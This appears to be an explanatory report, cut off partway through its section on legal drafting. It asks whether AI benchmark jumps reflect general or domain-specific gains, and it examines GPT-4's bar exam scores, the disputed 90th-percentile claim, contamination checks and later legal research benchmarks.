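# Capability jumps in multimodal language models: general improvement or gains in particular domains

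## What a capability jump is and three ways to explain one

A capability jump is a rise in a test score from one artificial intelligence (AI) model to the next that is much larger than earlier rises on the same test. In the best-known case, OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers in the United States. Later models made similar jumps on mathematics contests and tests in other fields.

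Readers of such a result will want to know what else the model has become better at. A law firm may wonder whether the model can now draft contracts, and a cyber defence official may wonder whether a model that improved sharply in mathematics has also become much better at finding software flaws. They cannot tell from the score alone, because it may reflect a general rise in ability, a gain that the developer trained for in one field, or some feature of the test itself.

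Many of these models are multimodal, which means they take images, and sometimes audio or video, as well as text. GPT-5, for example, processes text, images and audio, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users care whether a system can do mathematics, not about any particular mathematics benchmark, and that the score is only evidence of that ability. Researchers often write as if the score and the ability were the same thing.

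### How developers train a model

Developers build these models in stages, and the stage that produced a gain is a clue to how widely the gain will spread.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio through the model, which learns to predict what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. The result is called a base model. Because the examples cover law, chemistry, cookery and almost every other subject, better pretraining can plausibly raise many scores together.

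In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked answers. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes how the model learns to produce each token (a word or part of a word) of a supplied example from the tokens before it. This is close to how models are pretrained on text, but the developer chooses the examples for a purpose. For example, a developer who wants better legal answers collects good legal answers.

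In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model tries a problem and a program rewards it if the final answer passes an automatic check, so nobody has to write out a solution. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the term, started from an existing method and replaced its "reward model", a second model that scores answers, with a verification function. This suits mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result, much better than it suits writing a legal brief. In *Tulu 3* the method brought targeted gains on benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while performance on other tasks held steady. That run was small, with roughly 10,000 prompts according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), so it is weak evidence about what much larger runs do.

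Everything after pretraining is called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when a model is used, while earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more pretraining. A developer can therefore raise a mathematics score substantially without pretraining a new model.

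### How steady progress can look like a jump

The link between ability and score usually has the shape of an S. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write it as

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is a slope that depends on how widely the difficulty of the individual tasks varies. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

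The formula becomes simpler in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. A model that solves 50 tasks out of 100 has one success per failure, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. A model that solves 88 has about 7.3 successes per failure, which gives log-odds of about 2. A model that solves 12 has log-odds of about −2. On this scale the S becomes a straight line, because log-odds equal α times (ability minus difficulty).

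Suppose α is 0.2 and four successive models each gain 10 points of ability. The table gives their scores on one test and on a second test that is 30 points harder.

| Ability minus difficulty of the first test | Log-odds on the first test | Score on the first test | Score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −2 | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2 | 88% | 2% |
| 20 | 4 | 98% | 12% |

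Ability rises by the same amount from each model to the next, but scores on the first test rise by 38 percentage points twice and then level off, while scores on the harder test barely change until the last model. The size of a jump also depends on the slope. With α at 0.4, a single 10-point rise in ability would raise a model's score from 50% to 98%.

Real scores behave in much the same way. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has compared results on OTIS Mock AIME, a contest-style mathematics test, with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model estimated from many benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 1% on the test, and the later OpenAI models o1-preview, o1 and GPT-5 scored 31%, 73% and 87%. Their index scores were 126, 135, 141 and 150. The largest gain on the test, 42 percentage points from o1-preview to o1, came with the smallest rise in the index.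 GPT-4 already scored 92% on GSM8K, an easier test, so that test could show little of this progress. On FrontierMath, a much harder one, GPT-5 reached only 25%.

These figures illustrate the curve but do not prove it, because Epoch AI calculates the index partly from the same scores. Scores also vary around the curve. Three models with an index of about 136 scored 22%, 38% and 51% on OTIS Mock AIME, and general ability, as measured by the index, cannot explain that spread.

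Epoch AI notes that near 0% and near 100%, where the curve is flat, models with a wide range of abilities get almost the same score. A benchmark is saturated when the best models have reached the upper end of the curve and their scores no longer distinguish them.

Log-odds are a reasonable way to correct for the squeezing of scores near a test's floor and ceiling, but they are not a neutral measure of ability. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the logistic curve is a convention, that other curves can fit benchmark data just as well, and that the choice of curve determines how large each step in ability appears. On this view, a higher score is fair evidence that one model is better than another, but not of how much better. The essay also concedes that changing the curve would leave the broad picture of progress much the same. Log-odds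 are therefore a poor basis for saying that one model was twice as large a leap as another.

### Three explanations

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, described two of the explanations in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. He asks why models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once and imagines two worlds that would produce this pattern.

According to the single-ability explanation, which describes the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. Burnham sees something like this in the early years of large language models, when systems trained only to predict the next word of web text overtook specialised ones on many language tasks. If this explanation is right, a large gain on a bar exam is evidence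 that the model has also improved at chemistry and programming.

In the "contingent" world, which is the separate-abilities explanation, models can have many separate abilities, and each needs its own work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that do many things and developers work on each one. Burnham's example is AlphaGo, which was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Under this explanation, a leap on a bar exam is evidence about the model's legal ability, and perhaps about the legal material the developer collected.

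Burnham's main point is that benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. If a new model gains ten points each in law, mathematics and programming, one improvement may have raised all three scores, or three teams with separate training data may have raised one each. The results would be identical, so even a high correlation between the scores would not show which had happened. His own statistical findings made him slightly more inclined to believe in the contingent world, though he does not call them strong evidence.

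In the contingent world, developers have to pay for every gain on every benchmark, so broad progress continues only while they have the funding. In the deep world, a developer may end up with an ability it never sought.

A model with one underlying ability could still be jagged, meaning that its strengths and weaknesses look uneven beside a person's, because tasks that are hard for people may be easy for models, and vice versa. This weakens an objection that critics of the single-ability view often raise. The *ADELE technical blog*, for example, calls it inconsistent to hold that models are jagged and also that they have only one to three underlying abilities. A strict single-ability view does, however, rule out one model being better at programming while another is better at mathematics, by more than chance would explain.

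In both of Burnham's worlds, the scores reflect ability. Under the measurement explanation, all or part of a jump comes from how the test was chosen or scored, or how its results were compared with people's. One common cause is contamination, where a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them. Kearns lists others: errors in the answer key and selective reporting of results by companies. He also cites studies in which small changes to a question, such as different names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores sharply.

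The scoring rule can produce a jump by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a benchmark that counts a success only when an underlying score passes a threshold. That score may rise smoothly while the benchmark result jumps from failure to success. If a problem has ten steps and all must be right, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves about 3% of such problems. At 90% per step it solves about 35%, and at 99% about 90%.

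In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly in larger ones. On a modular arithmetic task, for example, accuracy began to climb only once training had used about 10²² calculations. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might be an illusion. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they found that all-or-nothing measures showed sharp jumps where smoother measures of the same models showed steady improvement.

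That reply does not explain away every jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports breakthroughs that remained visible on continuous measures. Models with the same training data and settings but different random starting points fell into separate clusters, some that had learned a concept and some that had not. Larger models were more likely to have learned it. The experiments used toy models and partly reset language models, because training many full-size ones would cost too much, so it is uncertain how often this happens in commercial systems.

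Different jumps can have different explanations, and more than one can apply to the same jump. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) found that results in most subjects closely followed a general trait, while a smaller group departed from it substantially. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, gives more support to separate abilities. Post-trained models did much better than their base versions but were uneven across the skills tested, and the paper concludes that post-training had added particular skills rather than a general linguistic intelligence. A jump on a bar exam could result from a combination of a broad rise in ability, extra legal training data and a flattering comparison with human candidates.

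### Questions to put to each case

One check is to test the model on new tasks. If it does well on published questions but badly on new ones of the same kind, the likely reason is contamination or narrow practice. Burnham proposes a stronger check, which is to find an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and see whether scores on it follow general capability. He says this is hard because outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it. Epoch AI now publishes something close to this check, comparing each model's results on the board game Earthborne Rangers with the score that Epoch's general index would predict.

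Explaining a jump requires knowing which other scores rose and by how much. A rise in mathematics alone is consistent with separate abilities, but a rise across fields is consistent with either of Burnham's worlds, so the size of each gain matters. Log-odds allow a fairer comparison of gains when one test is near its floor and another near its ceiling. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* also recalculates a model's index using only the benchmarks of one field, so that it can be compared with the overall index. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does better in mathematics than its general level implies. Kearns adds that we should speak of a mathematical ability only if results on mathematics benchmarks agree more closely with one another than with results on, say, a geography quiz.

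An explanation of what changed in training has to leave out changes in how testers ran the model. In Epoch AI's data, the same model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 22% on OTIS Mock AIME without extra reasoning and 58% when it could write up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning before answering. On FrontierMath, it scored 3% either way.

Where training did change, outsiders often cannot find out how. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that leading models go through many rounds of training and that their developers have not released the full details. Some developers train several specialised models and merge them into one. Outside researchers have to infer the training from the pattern of scores, or experiment on open models by changing one thing at a time.

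## GPT-4's exam results in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 as the successor to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first public version of ChatGPT. The company disclosed nothing about GPT-4's size and very little about its training data, but its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives scores on more than 30 exams and contests written for people. The result that drew the most attention was on a simulated bar exam, which GPT-4 passed with a score that OpenAI placed in the top 10% of test takers.

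### How OpenAI ran and scored the exams

OpenAI used recent official exam papers or bought practice papers from publishers of study guides. For multiple-choice sections, it showed the model a few worked examples from a similar exam, and the model wrote an explanation for each question before choosing a letter. OpenAI obtained most of these sections in pairs, adjusted its method on one, and ran the model once on the other for the final score.

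Written answers were more expensive to mark, so the model answered each written question only once, with no adjustment beforehand. Contractors experienced in marking the relevant exam graded the formal essays. OpenAI marked the other written answers itself, using the official guides. It then combined the scores for each part using published score charts and looked up percentiles in the most recent score distributions it could find.

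A team from outside OpenAI gave GPT-4 the bar exam. Its members came from Casetext, a legal AI company, and CodeX, a Stanford University centre for legal technology.

Codeforces, a programming contest site, rates people on a scale like the one used in chess. OpenAI tested each model in simulations of ten recent contests, allowed ten attempts at each problem and calculated where the model's rating would settle. In about half of the simulations, the model solved no problems and received a rating of zero, which lowered its average.

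The table gives eight of the results, with percentiles in brackets. The LSAT is the admission test for American law schools and the SAT is a university entrance test. AP (Advanced Placement) exams are university-level exams for school students, with marks from 1 to 5. The AMC 10 and AMC 12 are mathematics contests for school students.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 without images | GPT-4 with images |
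|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213 (10th) | 298 (90th) | 298 (90th) |
| LSAT | 149 (40th) | 161 (83rd) | 163 (88th) |
| SAT Math (out of 800) | 590 (70th) | 690 (89th) | 700 (89th) |
| AP Calculus BC (out of 5) | 1 (0–7th) | 4 (43rd–59th) | 4 (43rd–59th) |
| AMC 10 (out of 150) | 36 (10th–19th) | 36 (10th–19th) | 30 (6th–12th) |
| AMC 12 (out of 150) | 30 (4th–8th) | 48 (19th–40th) | 60 (45th–66th) |
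| AP English Language (out of 5) | 2 (14th–44th) | 2 (14th–44th) | 2 (14th–44th) |
| Codeforces rating | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |

### Which scores rose

GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the bar exam and AP Calculus BC. On the calculus exam, GPT-3.5 received the lowest possible mark and GPT-4 the second highest. GPT-4's LSAT and SAT Math scores were also clearly higher.

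GPT-4 scored no higher than GPT-3.5 on English and writing exams. Each model received a 2 in both AP English Language and AP English Literature, and 4 out of 6 in the writing section of the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools. On Codeforces, a competitive programming site, GPT-4's rating was 50% higher than GPT-3.5's, but it still ranked below 95% of users.

GPT-4 with images scored near the 89th percentile on SAT Math but did no better than chance on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for 15-year-olds. Each AMC paper has 25 questions with five choices each, and a correct answer earns 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer nothing. The scores imply that GPT-4 with images answered 5 questions correctly on the AMC 10 and GPT-3.5 answered 6. On the AMC 12, which is meant for older students, GPT-4 with images answered 10 correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 5. Random guessing would produce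 5 correct answers on average. A blank paper would score 37.5 points, more than either model scored on the AMC 10 and more than GPT-3.5 scored on the AMC 12.

Part of the contrast arises because SAT candidates are a broad group of university applicants, while AMC entrants are mostly students who like mathematics. Each AMC paper also has only 25 questions, so luck alone can easily shift a score by two questions in either direction. The doubling on the AMC 12 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the small fall on the AMC 10 means very little. Later models did far better on contest mathematics.

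### What image input added

GPT-4 could take images as well as text, and OpenAI ran the exams both with and without images. When a multiple-choice question included a picture, the text-only version received a tag with a meaningless file name instead. The scores without images are therefore a lower limit on what the model could have scored with a good description of the picture.

Images made little difference to most of the scores in the table. The bar exam score was the same with and without them, while SAT Math rose by 10 points and the LSAT by 2. One of the larger effects was on the GRE's quantitative section, where the score rose from 157 to 163 out of 170 (about the 62nd percentile to the 80th). Scores on the two AMC papers changed in opposite directions, by two questions on one and one on the other, differences small enough to be chance.

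OpenAI's test design also hid some of the effect of images. For written questions, its staff described any diagram in words and gave GPT-4 the description. They ran GPT-4 once on these questions and used the same answers for the scores with and without vision, so the written half of AP Calculus BC could not have shown a benefit from images, however well GPT-4 read graphs. The exam results show that GPT-4's leap over GPT-3.5 did not depend on its ability to see, but they are a poor test of that ability. Later vision benchmarks test it more directly.

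### Checks for contamination

OpenAI searched GPT-4's pretraining data for the exam questions. It removed spaces and symbols from both, then took three random 50-character pieces from each question. If any piece appeared in the pretraining data, OpenAI counted the question as contaminated. It then scored the exam again without the contaminated questions and published the lower of the two results.

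The search found no contaminated questions in the bar exam, the exam with GPT-4's most famous gain. It flagged 39% of the LSAT and 79% of AP English Language, and the latter showed no gain. This is evidence against memorisation as a simple explanation for the whole pattern, although English exams often quote published prose, which a text search would match even if the model had never seen the question.

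Removing the flagged questions raised GPT-4's LSAT score from 163 to 169, but this doesn't rule out a benefit from contamination. Kaitchup's newsletter article *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4* points out that nobody knows what the removed questions were like. If they were the hardest ones, the score would rise for that reason alone. No human candidate sat the shortened exam either, so its percentile has no proper comparison group.

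OpenAI acknowledged several limits of the search. It can miss a question that appears in the training data with slightly different wording, and it can flag one because of a harmless shared phrase. It covered only the questions, not the answers. OpenAI did not search its post-training data, which it considered too small to be likely to contain any particular question.

In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that OpenAI may have broken a basic rule of machine learning by testing GPT-4 on its training data. They thought using human exams at all was a bigger problem, because language models solve problems differently from people. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a later study of other models on bar exam questions, likewise could not guarantee what its models' pretraining data contained. For the bar exam, the evidence that GPT-4 had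 not trained on the questions is that a rough search, which only OpenAI could run, did not find them in the training data.

### The bar exam study by Katz and colleagues

The team that ran the bar exam published its own account. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, tested GPT-4 on all three parts of the Uniform Bar Exam, the version that many American states use:

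- 200 multiple-choice questions, worth 200 points;
- six essays on points of law, worth 120 points;
- two practical tasks, such as drafting a memo from a file of documents, worth 80 points.

On the multiple-choice part, GPT-4 answered 75.7% of questions correctly, compared with 49.2% for ChatGPT and an average of about 68% for people. A program marked the answers, and the team averaged three runs for each combination of prompt and settings.

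The written parts needed more judgement. The team gave the models one subquestion at a time and lightly reworded some into full sentences, because both models then wrote more detailed answers. Two of the authors, a law professor and a practising attorney, compared each answer with good answers published by state bars and agreed on a mark out of 6. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 on both the essays and the practical tasks, while ChatGPT averaged 3.0 on the essays and 2.8 on the practical tasks. GPT-4's worst answers contained plain legal errors, such as miscalculating how to divide the assets of an invalid trust and misapplying the Rule Against Perpetuities, a property rule that law students also find hard.

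On the Uniform Bar Exam, GPT-4 scored 157 points for multiple choice, 84 for the essays and 56 for the practical tasks, for a total of 297. ChatGPT scored 213. OpenAI reports 298 for GPT-4, with the extra point in the multiple-choice part. States set their pass marks between 260 and 273, so GPT-4 would have passed in all of them.

Katz and colleagues took this as evidence that language models were advancing rapidly and could support legal services, which many people cannot afford. They also warned that GPT-4 could invent sources and misread facts, and advised keeping a person involved in any legal use. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), an announcement from Katz's university, Illinois Tech, went further and said the result proved that AI could perform complex legal tasks as well as people or better. Passing an exam cannot prove this, and researchers later tested models on legal work itself.

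Even within law, the gains were uneven. From ChatGPT to GPT-4, accuracy on contracts questions rose from 48.5% to 88.1%, but on real property only from 67.8% to 79.7%. A ceiling effect does not explain the difference, since the log-odds rose by about 2.1 for contracts and 0.6 for real property. GPT-4 did better than the average student in five of the seven subjects and worse in constitutional law and torts. The authors said they did not fully understand why.

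### How one score gets two percentiles

The dispute over GPT-4's rank comes from the choice of comparison group, not from a mistake by OpenAI or Katz and colleagues in adding up the score. A percentile is the share of that group that scored lower, so the same score has a higher percentile in a weaker group.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find the source of GPT-4's reported 90th-percentile result. The body that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for this one, although it cited sources for other exams. Katz and colleagues mentioned in a footnote to an early draft that GPT-4 approached the 90th percentile on a chart "generally available online". The best-known charts came from Illinois, which published them until 2019 for its own similar exam. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

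The bar exam is held in July and February. Most law graduates take it in July, and many who fail try again in February. In February 2021, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-time candidates. Repeat candidates score much lower. In Illinois in February 2023, 35% of them passed, compared with 62% of first-time candidates. A chart of February scores therefore compares GPT-4 mainly with people who have already failed.

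A worked example shows how much this matters. The Illinois charts put the middle candidate at about 282 in July and 264 in February. Suppose that scores in both groups follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, around those values. Suppose also that both have a standard deviation of 30 points, a round number for the spread of scores. The position of a score is then

z = (score − mean) / standard deviation.

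GPT-4's score of 298 gives a z of (298 − 282) / 30, or 0.53, in July and (298 − 264) / 30, or 1.13, in February. If scores are normally distributed, about 70% of test-takers score below 298 in July and about 87% do in February. The same answers therefore rank 17 percentile points higher in February.

The choice of group also changes the apparent size of the jump. GPT-3.5's score of 213 would be at about the 1st percentile in July and the 4th in February. The same 85-point rise is therefore a rise of 69 percentile points in July and 83 in February.

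### GPT-4's rank among July candidates, first-time candidates and those who passed

Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile in three groups other than February candidates. For July candidates, he used the Illinois chart. About 23% of July candidates nationally are repeaters, so he also estimated GPT-4's percentile among first-time takers.

No one publishes that distribution, so he had to estimate it. The average first-time candidate scores 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. Examiners scale the written half to match, so he doubled the figure to get a mean of 287.6 for the whole exam. He calculated a standard deviation of about 35 points from New York's pass mark and the share of first-time candidates who fail there. He then assumed a normal distribution and used it to calculate the percentiles.

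The comparison with people who had passed excludes everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. About 31% of first-time candidates scored below 270, and 62% scored below GPT-4. So of every 100 first-time candidates, 69 remain in the comparison, and GPT-4 outscored 31 of them, or about 45%.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
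| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Other accounts of these results sometimes differ by a few points because Martínez's own figures vary, though not enough to affect the argument. The tables and results section of the 2024 paper put GPT-4 at the 45th percentile of those who passed, while the abstract gives the 48th, which is the value in his tables for a round score of 300. For first-time candidates, the abstract of his 2023 working paper gives the 63rd percentile, while the published paper gives the 62nd.

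The 15th percentile for written answers is the least certain number in the table. To get it, Martínez excluded everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, as if they had all failed the exam. He calls this assumption implausible but expects the errors on the two halves to balance out. However, some of the people he excluded did pass, because strong multiple-choice answers can make up for weak essays. GPT-4's true position among people who passed was therefore probably somewhat higher than the 15th percentile.

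A high percentile on this exam may also mean less than it seems to, because candidates only need to pass and gain nothing from scoring well above the passing mark. On the LSAT, by contrast, a higher score helps an applicant get into a better law school.

### The essay grades and the multiple-choice score

Martínez next checked whether GPT-4's score of 298 was valid. He repeated the multiple-choice part with the same questions and similar prompts, using 50 runs instead of Katz and colleagues' 18. GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 75.7% in the original study.

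He also tried other prompts. GPT-4's accuracy was 70.9% when it was simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5% when it was given instructions and several example answers. These figures correspond to about 150 and 164 points on the multiple-choice half, which are the 70th and 95th percentiles among July candidates. Changing only the prompt can therefore move GPT-4 by 25 percentile points, although it would pass the whole exam with either prompt if its written marks stayed the same.

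He could not confirm the written score in this way, and he found three faults in the grading:

- Official graders use a detailed marking guide for each question. Katz and colleagues compared GPT-4's essays with good answers from Maryland, and no one has published the marks that those answers received.
- Official graders receive training in marking this exam, while the authors who graded GPT-4 were lawyers who reported no such training.
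- Official graders first mark 30 practice essays without knowing who wrote them, until their marks agree. The two authors knew that they were marking a model.

Katz and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They said they could not reproduce the official marking process but had tried to mark conservatively. They also said they had sent samples to other lawyers, who gave marks as high or higher. Martínez replied that those lawyers would have lacked the same guide and training.

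The 84 points for essays may also be inaccurate, because Katz and colleagues seem to have converted marks into points in simple proportion. The average mark of 4.2 out of 6 is 70%, and 84 is 70% of the 120 points available. Examiners instead adjust written scores to the spread of the multiple-choice scores.

These doubts affect GPT-4's percentile rank much more than whether it passed. It scored 28 points above a pass mark of 270, and Martínez agrees that the essay grades would have to be wildly wrong for it to have failed. But an error of only 9 points would lower its written work from the 48th percentile of July candidates to the 31st.

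### What remains of the jump

Martínez refutes the claim that GPT-4 outperformed 90% of bar exam takers. A fair comparison puts it between the 60th and 70th percentiles of all candidates and slightly below the median of those who passed. He also questions whether the exam measures legal skill, since it tests general principles that may differ from a particular state's law, and practicing law does not involve answering multiple-choice questions.

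Martínez does not dispute the rise in the score itself. GPT-4 scored about 85 points higher than GPT-3.5, a difference of roughly 2.4 standard deviations among first-time candidates. He calls this improvement impressive, and perhaps more impressive than OpenAI's figures suggested, because he ranks GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, while OpenAI had ranked it at the 10th.

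The multiple-choice results are the strongest evidence, since a program marked them and another researcher reproduced them. They also show that progress was slower before GPT-4. The version of GPT-3 that Katz and colleagues tested answered 34.2% of questions correctly, GPT-3.5 answered 45.1%, ChatGPT 49.2% and GPT-4 75.7%. In log-odds, the last rise was about 1.2, nearly twice the two earlier rises combined. In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), Bommarito and Katz had predicted that a language model would soon pass the multiple-choice part, though the best model available at the time was still about 17 percentage points behind human candidates.

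Martínez found it especially surprising that GPT-4's gain on the bar exam, 80 percentile points on OpenAI's figures, far exceeded its gain on any other test. He gave the LSAT gain as 40 points and the gain in GRE writing as zero. Half of the bar exam consists of written answers, so he took the lack of progress on other writing tests as a further reason to distrust the essay grades. His suspicion is fair, but bar essays reward knowledge of legal rules more than AP English does, and a model could improve at one without improving at the other.

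His own corrections make GPT-4's gain on the bar exam look less exceptional. Among July candidates, it shrinks to 67 percentile points, from GPT-3.5's 1st percentile to GPT-4's 68th. OpenAI's results show a gain of about the same size outside law, in the semifinal of the USA Biology Olympiad, a contest for school students. GPT-3.5 was at about the 32nd percentile there and GPT-4 at the 99th or above.

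The scores that stayed flat are harder to reconcile with a general improvement in ability, though the AMC 10 result is easy to explain because both models scored near the bottom of the scale. On GRE writing, both models got the same score, near the middle of the human range, with room to rise or fall. The marks are coarse and at most two people graded each essay, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed, but one as large as the improvement in law would have been hard to miss.

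OpenAI said it did not train GPT-4 specifically for these exams. It did add practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and the harder MATH, to the training data, so some of the model's mathematical ability came from targeted training. OpenAI also compared GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that uses people's judgements of a model's answers. The average score on the multiple-choice exams was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, which suggests that the gains came mainly from pretraining. A larger and better pretraining run could have improved many abilities at once, as the single-ability explanation predicts. The run could also have included much more legal and scientific text than GPT-3.5's did, and OpenAI has not published the information needed to settle the question.

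## Legal work after the bar exam

The bar exam covers only part of what lawyers do. Legal work has roughly six parts: recalling rules, spotting the legal issues in a client's story, applying rules to facts, finding and citing the statutes and court decisions that support an answer, drafting documents, and handling a long matter from start to finish. Exam candidates do the first three and draft a few short documents. They do no research, and no task lasts more than a few hours.

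Later tests suggest that the gains in exam scores carried over well to short questions about legal rules but much less well to research and long assignments, although scores on the last two rose quickly during 2026.

### Recalling rules, spotting issues and applying rules to facts

The LegalBench benchmark covers all three skills in short tasks. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest score in early 2026, at 87.4%. The top 15 models were within about 4 percentage points of one another, so LegalBench could barely distinguish them. Because its overall score combines six kinds of reasoning, it cannot show whether models improved more at recalling rules than at spotting issues.

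CaseLaw v2 tests whether a model can answer from supplied documents, in this case recent American and Canadian court decisions that mostly date from after the models' training data ended. GPT-5.1 led with 73.4%. The older GPT-4.1 came second with 69.9%, ahead of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, which both scored about 66%. Stanford HAI notes that models tended to rely on general knowledge even when instructed to use the documents. Good recall of the law may therefore help little with reading a file closely, and may even interfere with it.

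Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, ran both tests and several of the other main legal tests of 2025 and 2026, so the evidence depends heavily on one organisation.

There is less evidence on issue spotting specifically. *LegalWorld* (2026) simulates a lawsuit from the first consultation to the trial and scores each skill separately. The three models it tested, GPT-5.2, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5-Plus, scored between 0.62 and 0.67 for issue spotting and between 0.53 and 0.58 for legal reasoning in court. It tested no models from GPT-4's time, so its scores cannot show whether issue spotting improved along with exam results. Models did get better at recalling rules and applying them in short questions, but their performance at applying rules to a supplied file did not improve reliably from one model to the next.

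### Finding and citing authority

Language models sometimes hallucinate, presenting something false as fact, such as a court case that does not exist. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a study of legal research tools, mentions more than 370 reported instances worldwide of practitioners using AI to prepare court submissions that contained invented citations or wrong legal analysis. Specialised tools reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues (2025) in which commercial legal AI tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

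For VLAIR, law firms supplied 200 research questions of the kind that arise in private practice. ChatGPT, three legal AI products and a group of lawyers from one American firm answered them in July 2025. The lawyers could use any research tool except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had produced it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the sources for 40% and presentation for 10%.

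The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was as accurate as the legal products, at about 80%, but scored 6 points lower than their average on sources. The lawyers did better on four of the ten question types, which Vals AI attributes to their judgement, grasp of context and handling of several jurisdictions.

The lawyers' score probably understates their ability. Graders compared each response with a law firm's reference answer, so the lawyers, who wrote briefly, lost marks for points they left out. The companies volunteered for the study and could withdraw before publication, and at least one of them was a Vals AI customer.

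Drozdov and colleagues at Vals AI later built a stricter test. Practising attorneys wrote 413 questions about American law, each with a rubric listing the criteria a correct answer must meet, about nine on average. The model works as an agent, deciding for itself when to search the web, look up court decisions or open a page. It has up to three hours. An answer is fully correct only if it meets every criterion and its citations lead to the authorities claimed. The table shows four of the 13 models, with and without research tools.

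| Model | Fully correct, with tools | Partial credit, with tools | Fully correct, no tools | Partial credit, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.7% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 6.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.8% | 75.4% | 6.5% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% | 2.2% | 42.6% |

The test without tools resembles an exam because the model has to answer from memory in one attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on this test when partial credit was counted. With tools, Gemini gave only about half as many fully correct answers as GPT-5.5. It cited an average of four authorities per answer, while GPT-5.5 cited nine. The gap in correct answers seems to come from how the models do research rather than how much law they know.

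About 41% of the failures involved a criterion that the attorneys had weighted most heavily, such as the central legal conclusion. In 4.3% of all runs, the answer met every criterion but failed the citation check. Searching more did not help by itself. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made 112 tool calls per question, compared with 29 for Claude Opus 4.8, and got 15.5% fully correct.

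Every model did worse on questions where authorities conflicted or several bodies of law applied. The models answered 20.4% of these questions fully correctly, compared with 29.9% of the others. VLAIR found a similar weakness a year earlier, with scores 14 points lower on questions about more than one jurisdiction.

Models did worse at legal research than on exam-style questions. In early 2026, the top-ranked model on LegalBench gave fully correct answers to only about one in five legal research questions.

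### Drafting

Two randomised trials tested whether AI helps people draft legal documents. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) asked law students to complete realistic tasks, some with GPT-4 and some without, and graded the results blind. GPT-4, which had outscored about two thirds of July candidates on the bar exam, made the students much faster but improved the quality of their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

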